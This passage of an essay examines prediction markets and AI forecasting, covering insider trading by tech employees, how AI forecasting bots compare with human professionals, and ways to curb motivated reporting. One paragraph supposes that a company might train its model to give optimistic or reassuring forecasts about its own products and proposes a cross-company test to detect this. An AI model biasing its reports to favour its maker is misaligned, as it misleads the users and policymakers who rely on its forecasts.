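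Short-term feelings can also move prices. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, a Polymarket contract implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year. The implied chance later fell to 5%. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage says in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that such bets show something about how the public feels. An alarming news story about AI could move a market about AI risk in the same way.

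### Staff who trade on what they know

An AI company employee can repeat the official launch date in public while betting against it under an alias on a prediction market. The market rewards the employee for revealing the truth, although the employer usually forbids it.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't disclose the trades. The report also describes 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts, many tied to the release dates of OpenAI's products. Some of these positions may have been lucky guesses by outsiders, so the number is only a rough guide to how common insider trading is.

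In the largest case involving a technology company, federal prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential company information (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The engineer bet on which people and topics Google would name as the most searched of 2025, not on AI (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). Google said that the engineer had found the data with a tool available to all its employees. In September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

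Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi once courted insiders because their bets bring information into the price. That argument is reasonable if accuracy is all that matters, but an insider's profits are evidence of access, not good judgment, and outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading. Employees could also bet that a product will be late and then delay it.

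In March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against betting on outcomes the trader can influence. Roberts (2026) reports in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* that Kalshi also introduced technology to block politicians and athletes from certain markets. If platforms enforce such rules on AI questions, prices will depend more on people who don't know when the next model is coming out. A company could instead run a private market for its staff, as Google has done. Employees could then bet against the official timeline without leaking it, but the public wouldn't see the price, and employees might worry that managers could identify them.

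### What AI forecasters change

AI forecasters are programs that typically combine a language model with tools for searching the news. They have no career or friendships to protect, and by summer 2026 the best were about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

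Four of the ten human professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, so users have to know which bots are good. The contests also cover short periods. Metaculus's spring round used 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, so its results can't show how well AI forecasts events in 2040.

AI forecasters may also depend on human forecasts. ForecastBench gives them the current market price on some of its questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. If a shared motive distorts the price, a bot that copies the price will copy the distortion. Metaculus has hidden the professionals' forecasts from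 the bots in its own contests to prevent such copying.

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if governments paused AI development. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. Testing whether forecasters can predict the effects of a pause is even harder, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without one. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

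Forecasting bots have also underestimated AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human forecasters and top bots gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which OpenAI did in September. The bots had no careers to protect, so this is some evidence that career concerns weren't the main reason for the error. The evidence would be stronger if we knew the bots hadn't relied on human forecasts.

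The companies that build the underlying models have a stake in the forecasts. A company could train its model to be optimistic about its products or reassuring about their dangers. This could happen unintentionally if the people who rate the model's answers during training prefer reassuring ones. Researchers could test for this cheaply by giving every company's model the same documents and asking it about every company's next product. If each model were too optimistic about its own maker's product but accurate about the others, the maker's influence would be a likely explanation.

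### Ways to reduce motivated reporting

Organisers can remove the incentive to gamble for first place by paying everyone according to their score, but each payment is then small. If they divide $10,000 among 500 people and pay each one $20 × (1 − Brier score), someone who exaggerates every forecast by 20 percentage points expects to lose only 80 cents. One large prize also attracts more attention, as Witkowski and colleagues note about the $1 million Netflix offered for better predictions of film ratings. Organisers who want a large prize should use many questions that don't all depend on the same few models.

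Forecasting platforms should give everyone the same questions, including some about their own employer and its competitors, so that people can't skip the ones that would expose them. Some people will leave instead, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to. Experts who have to answer questions outside their field may also copy the crowd's forecast.

A platform could publish each person's average score but keep their individual forecasts sealed until the questions resolve. Forecasters could still build a public reputation for accuracy, but investors and colleagues couldn't reward them for loyal answers unless they revealed those answers themselves. Readers would still see the group's forecast, but they couldn't ask the most pessimistic or optimistic person to explain their number. On questions about 2100, most forecasters would die before their forecasts were unsealed.

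Platforms can avoid rewarding early alarm, and avoid disputes over a company's announcement, by asking about a measured value on a fixed date and having someone with no stake in the answer settle the question. But independent judges cost money, and questions this precise leave out much of what people fear about AI.

Organisers can cheaply generate AI forecasts on hundreds of questions and compare them with an expert's. If the expert is much more optimistic than the AI about their own company but not about its competitors, organisers have reason to look more closely. They would have to wait for the results before drawing conclusions, because the expert may know more about the company than the AI does.
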